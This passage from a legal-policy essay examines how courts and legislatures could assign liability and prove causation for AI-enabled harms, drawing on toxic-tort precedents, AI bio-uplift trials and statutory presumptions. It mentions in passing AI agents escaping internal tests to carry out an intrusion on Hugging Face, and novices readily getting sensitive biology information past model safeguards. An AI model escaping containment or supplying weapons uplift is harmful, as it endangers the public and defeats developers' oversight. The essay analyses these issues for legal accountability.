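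Some members of Parliament did not accept the decision. In November 2025 the legal affairs committee was preparing to vote on whether to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### The debate in October 2026

The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. When the Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg on October 22, 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers the development and testing of AI, as Stanciuc reports.

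Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. She said the Greens and Socialists were on a "different planet" if they wanted more rules while Europe's AI companies were losing ground to American and Chinese rivals. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability (Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). A week earlier, Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

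Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers and fine them. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, objects that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. He is right about that gap, and the product rules fill it only for individuals with certain kinds of loss. Those rules already cover Van Sparrentak's example of the charger, since someone whose home it burned down could use them to bring a claim against its manufacturer.

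Kokalari's case for waiting is reasonable for consumer products, because no court has yet applied the new presumptions. Waiting is harder to justify for businesses, public bodies and victims of internal tests, because the directive mostly leaves them out, however well it works. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would help them less than its supporters suggest, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems. Van Sparrentak's broader act comes closer to addressing the problem. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Any new EU law would still need approval from the national governments that Síkela blames for the failure of the last proposal.

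## Proving which source caused the harm

A claimant who has shown carelessness or a defect can still lose if she cannot prove that it caused her harm. Judges know this problem best from toxic torts, lawsuits over drugs, chemicals and other substances that may have made people ill. A tumor caused by a chemical usually looks like one that would have grown anyway. Similarly, an attack carried out with a model's help may look just like one carried out without it. In toxic tort cases, courts have used statistics from scientists and occasionally changed what each side has to prove.

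### The probability that a model made the difference

Epidemiologists can tell from population studies whether a chemical causes cancer and roughly how many extra cases it produces, but not which patients' cancers it caused. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that whether the chemical caused a particular patient's cancer (specific causation) is therefore a legal question, which judges answer by adapting the scientists' figures to the preponderance standard.

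The most important figure is the relative risk (RR), the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. If the exposure causes the extra cases, the probability that it caused any particular case is (RR − 1)/RR.

If 10 of 1,000 people succeed in making a biological weapon without AI, and 15 of 1,000 similar people succeed with a model's help, the relative risk is 1.5. About 10 of the 15 would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that any one of the 15 successes depended on the model is 5/15, or one third. If 25 had succeeded with help, the relative risk would be 2.5 and the probability 15/25, or 60 percent. At a relative risk of exactly 2, the probability is 50 percent, which is why courts look for more than a doubling of risk. Green and colleagues report that some courts require this, while others accept a lower figure if other evidence supports the claim.

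Their guide was a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that federal judges consult. *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) revises or replaces every chapter and adds one on AI. Much of the epidemiology text carried over, according to a hostile blog post, *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

A strict doubling rule gives crude results. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, ask what would happen if everyone who fell ill after exposure to a substance sued. At a relative risk of 3, all of them would win, although a third would have fallen ill anyway. At 1.8, all would lose, although the substance had caused 44 percent of the cases. In the AI example, the victims of all 15 attacks would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the five that its model made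 possible.

Such a claim can fail before it reaches a jury, as it did in a Vermont case that Gold and colleagues reprint. A man who had worked for the Burlington fire department for 36 years died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and his estate sought workers' compensation. His experts relied on eight studies, only two of which had found a relative risk above 2. A combined analysis put the relative risk at 1.51, which makes the probability of causation 34 percent, almost the same as for the 15 attacks. The trial judge used a relative risk of 2 as a benchmark, excluded the experts' opinions and ended the case. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2010. Chief Justice Reiber dissented because he thought the judge had decided a question that belonged to the jury. He seems right, since a study's average is a poor reason to keep jurors from hearing what was unusual about the man.

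### Why the choice of comparison matters

Broadbent (2015) argues in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that the formula gives only a minimum. Smoking can cause lung cancer even in someone who would otherwise have developed it for genetic reasons. Likewise, an attacker might follow a model's instructions even though he could have carried out the attack without them. It is less clear that the developer should then be liable, because courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

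The average can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attackers have some scientific training, and the model raises the number of successes from 1 to 5 among them and from 9 to 10 among the other 900. The overall relative risk is still 1.5, but the model probably caused a trained attacker's success and probably did not cause an untrained attacker's. A claimant would therefore want evidence about the attacker's background as well as the model's capabilities.

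A model may also encourage people to attempt attacks they would never otherwise have tried. If it attracted another 1,000 attackers who succeeded at the same rate, there would be 30 successes instead of the 10 expected without the model, and the model would account for two thirds of the total. A trial that gives everyone the same task cannot measure this effect.

Developers will prefer to use an attacker with a rival's model as the comparison instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3, an existing model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither offered "material bio uplift". Comparing two models helps decide whether a release makes the world more dangerous, but it doesn't measure what either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

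| Comparison | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Relative risk | Probability that the model made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All attackers, compared with no AI | 10 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Attackers with some training | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5 | 80% |
| Attackers without training | 9 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 1.1 | 10% |
| All attackers, including those the model encouraged to try | 10 of 1,000 | 30 of 2,000 | 3 (by number of successes) | 67% |
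| All attackers, compared with a rival model | 14 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 1.07 | 7% |

If courts accepted the defense that an attacker could have caused the same harm with a rival model, every developer could avoid liability by pointing to another. Courts have rejected a similar excuse when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, and they hold both fire-setters liable. But both fires reached the house, whereas the attacker never used the rival model, so a court would have to extend the rule.

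### What a trial of AI help can prove

The figures above are invented because nobody has a count of attempts to make biological weapons. Researchers can instead measure how much AI helps people with harmless versions of the same work. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether this would help a beginner in a laboratory.

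Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do biology tasks. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

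Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the formula, 1.42 corresponds to a 30 percent probability of causation and 2.62 to 62 percent. The trial is therefore consistent both with AI making no difference and with AI being the probable cause of a novice's success.

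This trial is weak evidence that chatbots do not help people make viruses, though a developer might cite it as proof. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which is roughly the size of effect that courts look for.

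The AI group also did better at some of the work. Its members met the required standard for growing cells about six days earlier on average, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, so it is limited evidence about a model from late 2026.

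The burden of persuasion would decide the outcome here. On this evidence, a claimant who had to prove general causation for novices with mid-2025 models would probably lose, and so would a developer that had to disprove it.

Tests on a computer give a very different picture. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to several companies' models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is good evidence that models can supply expert knowledge, but a correct answer is only one step toward a weapon. The two results are compatible if novices struggle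 mainly with the hands-on work.

Even a clear laboratory result would need to be converted into an estimate of real harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. The formula gives 80 percent for a fivefold effect and 50 percent for a doubling. The smaller increase in outbreak risk is not surprising, since some outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices or AI. A court should use the ratio for people like the actual attacker, if anyone can estimate it.

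Jurors might never hear any of this, because the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough. Judges disagree about how strict to be. In July 2026 the Second Circuit revived claims about the painkiller acetaminophen, ruling that the trial judge had wrongly excluded three of the claimants' experts, according to *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026), a blog post that strongly criticizes the decision.

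### The C8 science panel

The chemical company DuPont and residents of the Ohio River valley found a way to avoid disputing general causation in every case. DuPont's plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had released C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, into local drinking water. Under a class settlement that a court approved in 2005, the two sides jointly chose three independent epidemiologists. DuPont paid for their research, and about 69,000 people took part in a health survey.

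For each disease, the panel had to decide whether a link to C8 was more likely than not among the residents. If it found no probable link, the residents gave up their injury claims for that disease. If it found one, DuPont could no longer contest that C8 could cause the disease, but it could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

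About 3,550 people then had claims. In the first trial, in 2015, DuPont blamed Carla Bartlett's kidney cancer on obesity, and the jury awarded her $1.6 million. After losing two more trials, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed in 2017 to pay $670.7 million, an average of about $189,000 per claim. A further settlement in 2021 added $83 million for later cases.

The procedure suits AI in some ways. A neutral panel with access to a developer's unreleased models could run trials that no individual claimant could afford, and its findings would bind both sides. But C8 did not change during the seven years the panel studied it, whereas an AI panel that took that long would be reporting on obsolete models. An AI panel would work better if it were permanent and made findings about capabilities, such as breaking into a certain kind of network without human help, that applied to any model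 that showed them. Its negative findings should expire, because finding one generation of models harmless is no reason to dismiss claims about the next.

DuPont also had a strong reason to settle, since it faced thousands of identifiable neighbors and the source of the C8 was known. A developer has less reason to fund a panel before a catastrophe. Legislatures can impose something similar by listing accepted links in law, as they have for certain occupational diseases. The panel never had to identify a polluter, so its procedure doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whose model harmed her.

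### When one of several defendants did it

The best-known answer to that problem is *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters shooting at a quail both fired toward their companion, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose shot had struck the eye. The chance that it was either hunter's was 50 percent, too low to meet the ordinary standard of proof, so both would have escaped liability. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for all of it.

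The court reasoned that defendants are usually better placed to find out who caused the harm. That was hardly true of the hunters, but it is true of AI developers with good logs. If two companies were both running poorly contained agents on the night of an intrusion, each could search its records for traffic to the victim. Shifting the burden to them would give them a reason to search, and a company with careful records could clear itself.

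The rule works less well as the number of suspects grows. If ten developers had all been careless and each was equally likely to be the source, a company that could not prove it wasn't the source would have to pay for the attack, despite a 90 percent chance that another developer was the source. *Summers* also requires that everyone who might have caused the harm acted wrongfully and is a defendant. A victim could rarely show this if the attacker might have been an unknown person running a downloaded model. Hugging Face would have had this difficulty on July 16, when it still thought an open-weight model might be the source.

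California's highest court changed the approach for drug makers in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't identify which one had supplied her mother. The court thought it unfair to apply *Summers* when the real supplier might not be among the defendants. It held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its own market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

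Market share was a reasonable measure of responsibility for DES because the companies made it to the same formula, so one pill was as dangerous as another. Most courts have refused to use market share for products that vary in danger, such as those containing asbestos. AI models vary at least as much. Suppose one developer runs 6,000 agent tests a year and the agent escapes in three of them, while another runs 500 and the agent escapes in 20. The first developer runs 92 percent of the tests but accounts for only 13 percent of the escapes. Dividing damages by the number of tests would make the safer developer pay for most of the harm caused by the more dangerous one.

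A court could instead divide damages by each company's share of escapes. That would be fairer and would reward precautions, but it would depend on incident figures that developers do not yet have to publish. It would also tempt developers to record fewer of their escapes.

### When the defendant only added to a risk

British judges have gone further and imposed liability for increasing a risk. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), James McGhee developed dermatitis after working in hot, dusty brick kilns. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home with the dust still on his skin. His doctors could say that washing at work would have reduced the risk, but not that it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

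The Lords relied on the same idea in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly let workers breathe asbestos, and the workers later developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Scientists could not determine which employer's fibers had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule the workers would have lost against all of them. The Lords held every careless employer liable.

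*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) involved only one careless employer. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos at her factory job and in the air of her town, and the trial judge found that the job had raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18 percent. The company argued that her family had to prove that the job had doubled her risk. The UK Supreme Court rejected that requirement, so the company was liable in full, although the formula puts the probability of causation at only about 15 percent (0.18/1.18).

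Applied to AI, the *Sienkiewicz* approach would make a developer liable for nearly every attack that its model had slightly assisted. British courts are unlikely to go that far, because they have limited the exception to cases where science cannot identify the cause and the possible causes work in much the same way. The nearest AI equivalent is an attacker who consulted several careless companies' chatbots about the same problem, as participants in Zhang's study could. The exception fits less well when the other possible cause is the attacker's own skill.

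Making each defendant pay in proportion to the risk it created would be less harsh. The Lords chose this in 2006, but within months Parliament overruled them for mesothelioma, so that victims could collect full damages from any one employer. Proportional payment is attractive for AI because a developer that paid one third of the damages for each of the 15 attacks in the earlier example would pay the equivalent of full damages for five, the number its model caused. But each victim would have to recover the rest from the attacker, who probably could not pay.

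### The Canadian refusal to reverse the burden

The Supreme Court of Canada took a more cautious view in *Snell v. Farrell* (1990). During a cataract operation on Margaret Snell, Dr. Farrell noticed signs of bleeding behind her eye but carried on. She later lost the sight in that eye. The damage might have come from continuing the operation or from natural causes, and the experts could not say which. The trial judge, following one reading of *McGhee*, required Dr. Farrell to disprove causation.

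Justice John Sopinka rejected that approach because it could make defendants pay for injuries they had nothing to do with. But he let Snell keep her award. He held that judges do not need scientific certainty to find causation. When the facts lie mainly within the defendant's knowledge, he held, "very little affirmative evidence" can justify an inference of causation if the defendant offers no evidence against it. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), the court accepted liability for increasing a risk only in rare cases where several wrongdoers could each blame another.

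*Snell* seems well suited to a case in which it is clear whose agents did the damage but not whether better care would have stopped them. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a judge could infer from an ignored alert that stopping the test would have prevented the damage, unless the developer's transcripts suggested otherwise. But a judge may decline to draw that inference, and *Snell* does not help choose between two developers when the claimant knows equally little about both.

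American judges often reach similar results when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman died of a rare lung disease after taking an overdose that a naval hospital had prescribed by mistake. Judge Guido Calabresi, who also wrote the acetaminophen ruling, reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may find that the carelessness caused it. A developer that skipped a test for a dangerous behavior could face the same inference if its model later showed that behavior.

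California has a stronger precedent in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The court shifted the burden of persuasion to the hotel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Monitoring can likewise stop an AI agent from causing harm and record what it did. If a developer carelessly runs a test without monitoring, the claimant could cite *Haft* to argue that the developer should have to prove monitoring would have made no difference.

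Ramakrishnan argues that this leniency is an advantage of negligence over strict liability. Judges require less proof of causation when they have seen evidence that the defendant behaved badly. Under strict liability, they might see less of that evidence and become stricter about causation. He admits this is speculative. A legislature that adopts strict liability could avoid the risk by writing its own rule on causation.

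### Open weights and human attackers

None of these rules works well for open-weight models. A developer may have a record of a criminal using its hosted model, but it has nothing to disclose when he runs downloaded weights on his own computer, so shifting the burden to the developer would not produce better evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring claimants to prove causation therefore gives a company a reason to release a model's weights, which is the more dangerous option. He adds that negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find the release itself careless. The best evidence of which model the criminal used will probably be on his computer, and a private claimant usually has to wait for the police to find it.

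The criminal's choice may not excuse the developer if it was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized that whoever holds anthrax owes a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen might justify similar treatment, but the victim would still have to show that the criminal used the model and that it made a difference.

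The Future of Life Institute's model bill shifts the burden on a narrower point. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless the developer proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that someone else "substantially altered" the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. A proximate cause is one direct enough for the law to assign responsibility. If the developer proves both, whoever altered the model becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

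A company might publish its model's weights, after which an anonymous group retrains the model on data about pathogens and a third person uses the result in an attack. If jurors cannot decide whether the retraining or the original model's abilities made the attack possible, the company remains the manufacturer. That seems sensible, because the company can compare the two versions far more easily than a victim can. But if the company proves that the retraining was responsible, the victim is left with a claim against a group she may never find.

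A developer can blame someone else's alteration of its model only if the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering do not count, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would enable. Everyone in the industry knows that users can strip the safeguards from open weights, so that defense would almost always fail. The rule would therefore make publishing the weights of dangerous models very expensive. If legislators don't want that result, they should say which alterations excuse the developer.

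The bill also helps claimants when several companies contributed to one model. Each developer that trained the model, enhanced its capabilities or released its weights counts as a manufacturer, and a company found liable can seek contributions from the others. The claimant therefore does not have to separate the original developer's work from that of a company that built on it. But each company is liable only to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and the claimant must first prove which model the attacker used.

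## Laws that presume causation from a fixed list of facts

In toxic tort cases, each claimant has to prove causation, even if others have already sued over the same substance. Legislatures sometimes replace this proof with a fixed list of facts. A claimant who proves those facts wins on causation unless the other side proves a different cause. Congress has written such lists for vaccine injuries, for coal miners, and for soldiers who breathed toxic smoke overseas. Two German laws have no list of injuries and instead base the presumption on whether a particular facility or drug was capable of causing the damage.

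| Law | Trigger | Presumed fact | Permitted rebuttal | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Vaccine Injury Table | A listed injury that began within a listed time after a listed vaccine | The vaccine caused the injury | Proof that a known, unrelated factor caused it | A fund financed by a tax on vaccines |
| US black lung presumption | At least 15 years in underground coal mines or similar conditions, and a totally disabling lung impairment | Coal dust disease caused the disability | Proof that the miner does not have the disease, or that it caused no part of the disability | Usually the last mine operator to employ the miner for a year; otherwise a federal trust fund |
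| US PACT Act | Military service in a listed place and period, and a listed disease | Toxic exposure during service caused the disease | Affirmative evidence against exposure or causation | The federal government |
| German Environmental Liability Act, section 6 | A plant that was capable, in the circumstances, of causing the damage | The plant caused it | Proof that the plant ran properly, or that something else could have caused the damage | The plant's operator |
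| German Medicinal Products Act, section 84 | A drug that was capable, in the circumstances, of causing the injury | The drug caused it | Proof that something other than another drug could have caused it | The drug company |

### The Vaccine Injury Table

Congress created a compensation program for vaccine injuries in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits over childhood vaccines would lead to shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and generally cannot sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the program. Special masters, who are officers of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, decide the petitions. Petitioners do not have to prove fault, and a tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for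 the awards.

A petitioner who relies on the Table has to match the vaccine, injury and time period in one of its entries. The original version, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2016), covered a severe allergic reaction within 24 hours of a measles vaccine. A later version, reprinted in *Appendix A*, allows only four hours. Once she has matched an entry, the government has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that something unrelated to the vaccine caused the injury. The statute bars the government from relying on any "idiopathic, unexplained, unknown, hypothetical, or undocumentable" cause, so it loses when nobody knows what caused the injury. A similar clause in an AI law would stop a developer from rebutting a presumption by suggesting that an unidentified hacker might have been responsible.

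HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the program had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion by August 1, 2026. The nearly even split is misleading because more than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, when the court was clearing a backlog of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. Petitioners won 36 percent of the cases decided in fiscal year 2010 and 80 percent of those decided in 2025.

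Special masters seldom rule on causation in the cases petitioners win. Of the 11,050 successful petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the parties settled 59 percent, the government conceded 36 percent, and a court decided the other 5 percent. Much of the Table's effect probably comes from encouraging the government to settle, since the Congressional Research Service notes that settlements are particularly common for injuries on the list.

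### Injuries that are not on the Table

Margaret Althen received a tetanus vaccine in March 1997 and lost the sight in her right eye about three weeks later. The Table did not list her illness, so she had to prove causation herself. A special master rejected her claim because she had no peer-reviewed research linking the vaccine to it. On appeal, Judge Mayer held in *Margaret Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005) that the law did not require such research. A petitioner needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury, and a close relationship in time between the two. An expert's medical opinion can be enough.

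Mayer wrote that Congress had created a system in which "close calls regarding causation are resolved in favor of injured claimants". This does not shift the burden of persuasion. In the Federal Circuit's *White v. HHS* (2025), the petitioner argued that the evidence was evenly balanced and that this was enough to win, but the court disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) points out that *Althen* is still much less demanding than an ordinary lawsuit, because a person suing a manufacturer would have to prove fault as well as medical causation.

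### The rise in shoulder claims

A vaccinator who injects too high on the arm can injure the patient's shoulder. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added such injuries to the Vaccine Injury Table in March 2017. Three years later it proposed removing them, arguing in *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2020) that the listing had "dramatically increased" the number of petitions. Shoulder claims had risen from 5 in fiscal year 2010 to 711 in 2019, and made up 52.6 percent of all filings from 2017 to 2019.

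These figures only partly support the argument. Claims had already reached 433 in 2016, the last full year before the listing took effect. HHS had publicly discussed the change for years and had not always contested such claims before it took effect, so lawyers had good reason to file early. Total petitions rose from 447 in 2010 to 1,120 in 2016, then grew more slowly to 1,282 in 2019. The prospect of easy compensation seems to have attracted most of the new claims before the formal presumption existed.

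A rise in claims is not a failure if the injuries are real. HHS wrote that low standards of proof had encouraged dubious petitions, but the Justice Department had found altered medical records in only 27 of 2,214 shoulder cases. The complaint about cost is stronger because the median settlement was about $71,000, compared with about $22,500 for similar injuries in ordinary courts.

HHS's best argument concerned incentives. The person who gave the injection does not pay and, because the proceedings are generally sealed, may never learn that anything went wrong. A compensation fund for AI would have the same flaw if every developer paid the same tax regardless of its safety record. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting the fund recover its payments from careless developers and requiring it to tell a developer about every successful claim.

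HHS issued a rule removing shoulder injuries in January 2021 and later rescinded it, so they remain on the Table.

### The black lung presumption

Arvis Toler worked in and around West Virginia coal mines for 27 years, 16 of them underground, and smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for three decades. In 1993 he applied for federal benefits for black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. An administrative judge agreed that he was totally disabled but was not persuaded that the mines, rather than the cigarettes, were responsible. Congress had created the 15-year presumption in 1972 because it believed deserving miners were losing their claims. Toler had worked underground long enough to qualify for it, but Congress had repealed it in 1981.

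In March 2010, Congress restored the presumption for miners' claims that were filed after January 1, 2005, and still pending. Toler had filed again in 2008. This time his former employer had to rule out any connection between black lung and his disability. The judge found the X-rays inconclusive, which now counted against the company, and he rejected the opinions of its two experts. Toler won, and the federal appeals court upheld the award in *Eastern Associated Coal Corporation v. Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (King, 2015). The two claims show how much the outcome can depend on which side loses when the evidence is unclear, although the comparison is imperfect because Toler's health had worsened and he had new medical evidence.

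The effect on miners in general is harder to measure. The Department of Labor's *Division of Coal Mine Workers' Compensation (DCMWC)* puts the approval rate at 19 percent in fiscal year 2009. The rate stayed between 18 and 23 percent until 2014, then rose to 28 percent in 2015 and 34 percent in 2018. The increase came after the department's *Regulations Implementing the Byrd Amendments to the Black Lung Benefits Act* (2013) put the restored presumption into effect. But the most severe form of the disease has also become more common, according to *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, and sicker applicants would have won more often under any rule.

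By 2025 the approval rate had fallen back to 28 percent. It would have been 14 percent if the department had counted claims that miners withdrew or abandoned.

Earlier figures suggest that the rules greatly affect approvals. GAO's *Black Lung Program* (1990) found that about 90 percent of the department's approvals through 1988 were for pending and previously denied claims from March 1978 to March 1980. Temporary rules with more generous presumptions applied to those claims. GAO also attributed the low approval rates to less dusty mines and healthier miners.

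Black lung benefits law assigns payment to a company without determining whose dust caused the miner's disease. HCAMag's *Coal company must pay black lung benefits decades after miner left* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court held a company responsible for paying benefits to an electrician who had last worked underground in 1985, because it was the last operator to employ him for at least a year. An AI law could similarly make one company pay, such as the one that hosted the model, even when several had helped to build it, so that the victim would not be caught in a dispute among them.

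About 22,500 people received $153 million in black lung benefits in fiscal year 2025. Companies often contest the claims they have to pay. GAO found that 40 percent of approved claims led to an appeal, generally by the company liable for the benefits.

### The PACT Act

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan burned waste in open pits, and many veterans who breathed the smoke later became ill. Few had any record of what they had inhaled. Between 2007 and 2020, the Department of Veterans Affairs granted about 2,800 of some 12,600 burn-pit claims, or 22 percent.

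The PACT Act of 2022 lists more than 20 cancers and respiratory diseases. It presumes that a veteran who served in certain countries during certain years was exposed to toxic substances, and that the exposure caused any disease on the list. By May 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs had granted a million claims under the act, and it was approving roughly three quarters of those it decided. These figures also include claims from other groups the act covers, such as Vietnam veterans whose high blood pressure the law now attributes to the herbicide Agent Orange.

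In 2020 the National Academies had found inadequate evidence to link service in the region to most of the respiratory diseases they examined, but Congress put several of those diseases on the list anyway. In effect, it decided that the government, rather than sick veterans, should bear the expense when the science is uncertain. That choice is easier to justify when the government sent people into the smoke and pays fixed monthly benefits than when a private company could face unlimited damages.

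### German laws that ask what a plant or drug could do

Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 makes the operators of about a hundred kinds of industrial plant strictly liable for damage they cause through air, water or soil. Suppose the trees in an orchard die a week after something goes wrong at a nearby chemical plant. Under section 6, the court considers which substances the plant used and released, the weather, the timing and the type of damage. If the plant was capable of killing the trees in those circumstances, the court presumes that it did, without requiring evidence that similar plants have killed trees before.

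The presumption does not apply if the operator complied with its specific operating duties and nothing disrupted the plant's operation. If inspections during the relevant period found no violation, the law presumes that the operator complied. This exception encourages operators to keep careful records, but it does not help neighbors harmed by emissions within the permitted limits. An AI developer could use a similar exception by showing that it had followed its own safety framework. It could hardly do so if its agents had escaped from a test, since an escape would surely count as a disruption.

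The operator can also defeat the presumption by showing that something else could have caused the damage. This would be a serious weakness in an AI law, because after most intrusions a developer could point to a human hacker or someone running an open-weight model, as Hugging Face itself did before OpenAI came forward.

Section 84 of Germany's Medicinal Products Act has contained a similar presumption of causation since 2002. The court considers the drug's composition and dose, how long the patient took it, when the harm occurred, the symptoms, and the patient's health at the time. The patient's age or an earlier illness may count as another possible cause, but another drug generally does not, so two drug companies cannot each escape the presumption by blaming the other. An AI law could adopt the same rule to prevent a developer from escaping the presumption by blaming a rival's model.

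Nobody publishes official success rates for either law. Section 6 has produced few reported judgments, and German lawyers generally regard it as little used. Patients have lost most of the reported cases under section 84, including most of the suits over COVID-19 vaccines that courts had decided by 2025. The exception for other possible causes probably explains some of these losses, because most sick people have another possible cause for their illness.

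### Why the EU's Court of Justice refused an automatic presumption

In France, a man known in court as J.W. received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. In August he began to feel unwell, and in November 2000 doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued the manufacturer, and the family continued the case after he died in 2011. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease.

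In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a national court applying the EU's 1985 product liability rules could find a defect in a vaccine, and a causal link between that defect and a disease, from serious, specific and consistent evidence. Such evidence might include a short interval between vaccination and the disease, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases in other vaccinated people. But the national court must weigh all the evidence, including the manufacturer's, and conclude that a defect in the vaccine is the most plausible explanation.

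The Court of Justice also held that national legislatures and supreme courts may not decide in advance that certain facts always establish causation. Such a rule could make a manufacturer liable even when those facts were poor evidence in a particular case. Letting the manufacturer rebut the presumption would not solve this, because it would have to disprove causation before any judge had considered whether the claimant's evidence was convincing.

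J.W.'s family lost in October 2017, when France's highest civil court upheld a decision that their evidence was not strong enough. That result weighs against the fear, common at the time, that the earlier ruling would let courts ignore science.

The ruling limits what national authorities can do, but the EU can write presumptions into its own legislation. In 2024, it let courts presume a causal link when the damage is typical of a defect. A member state that wanted courts to presume causation automatically from a fixed list of facts in AI product liability claims would probably need EU legislation first. It would have more freedom if it paid victims from a public fund, as the United States does for vaccines, because paying from a fund does not make a manufacturer liable for a defective product.

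### What an AI list could contain

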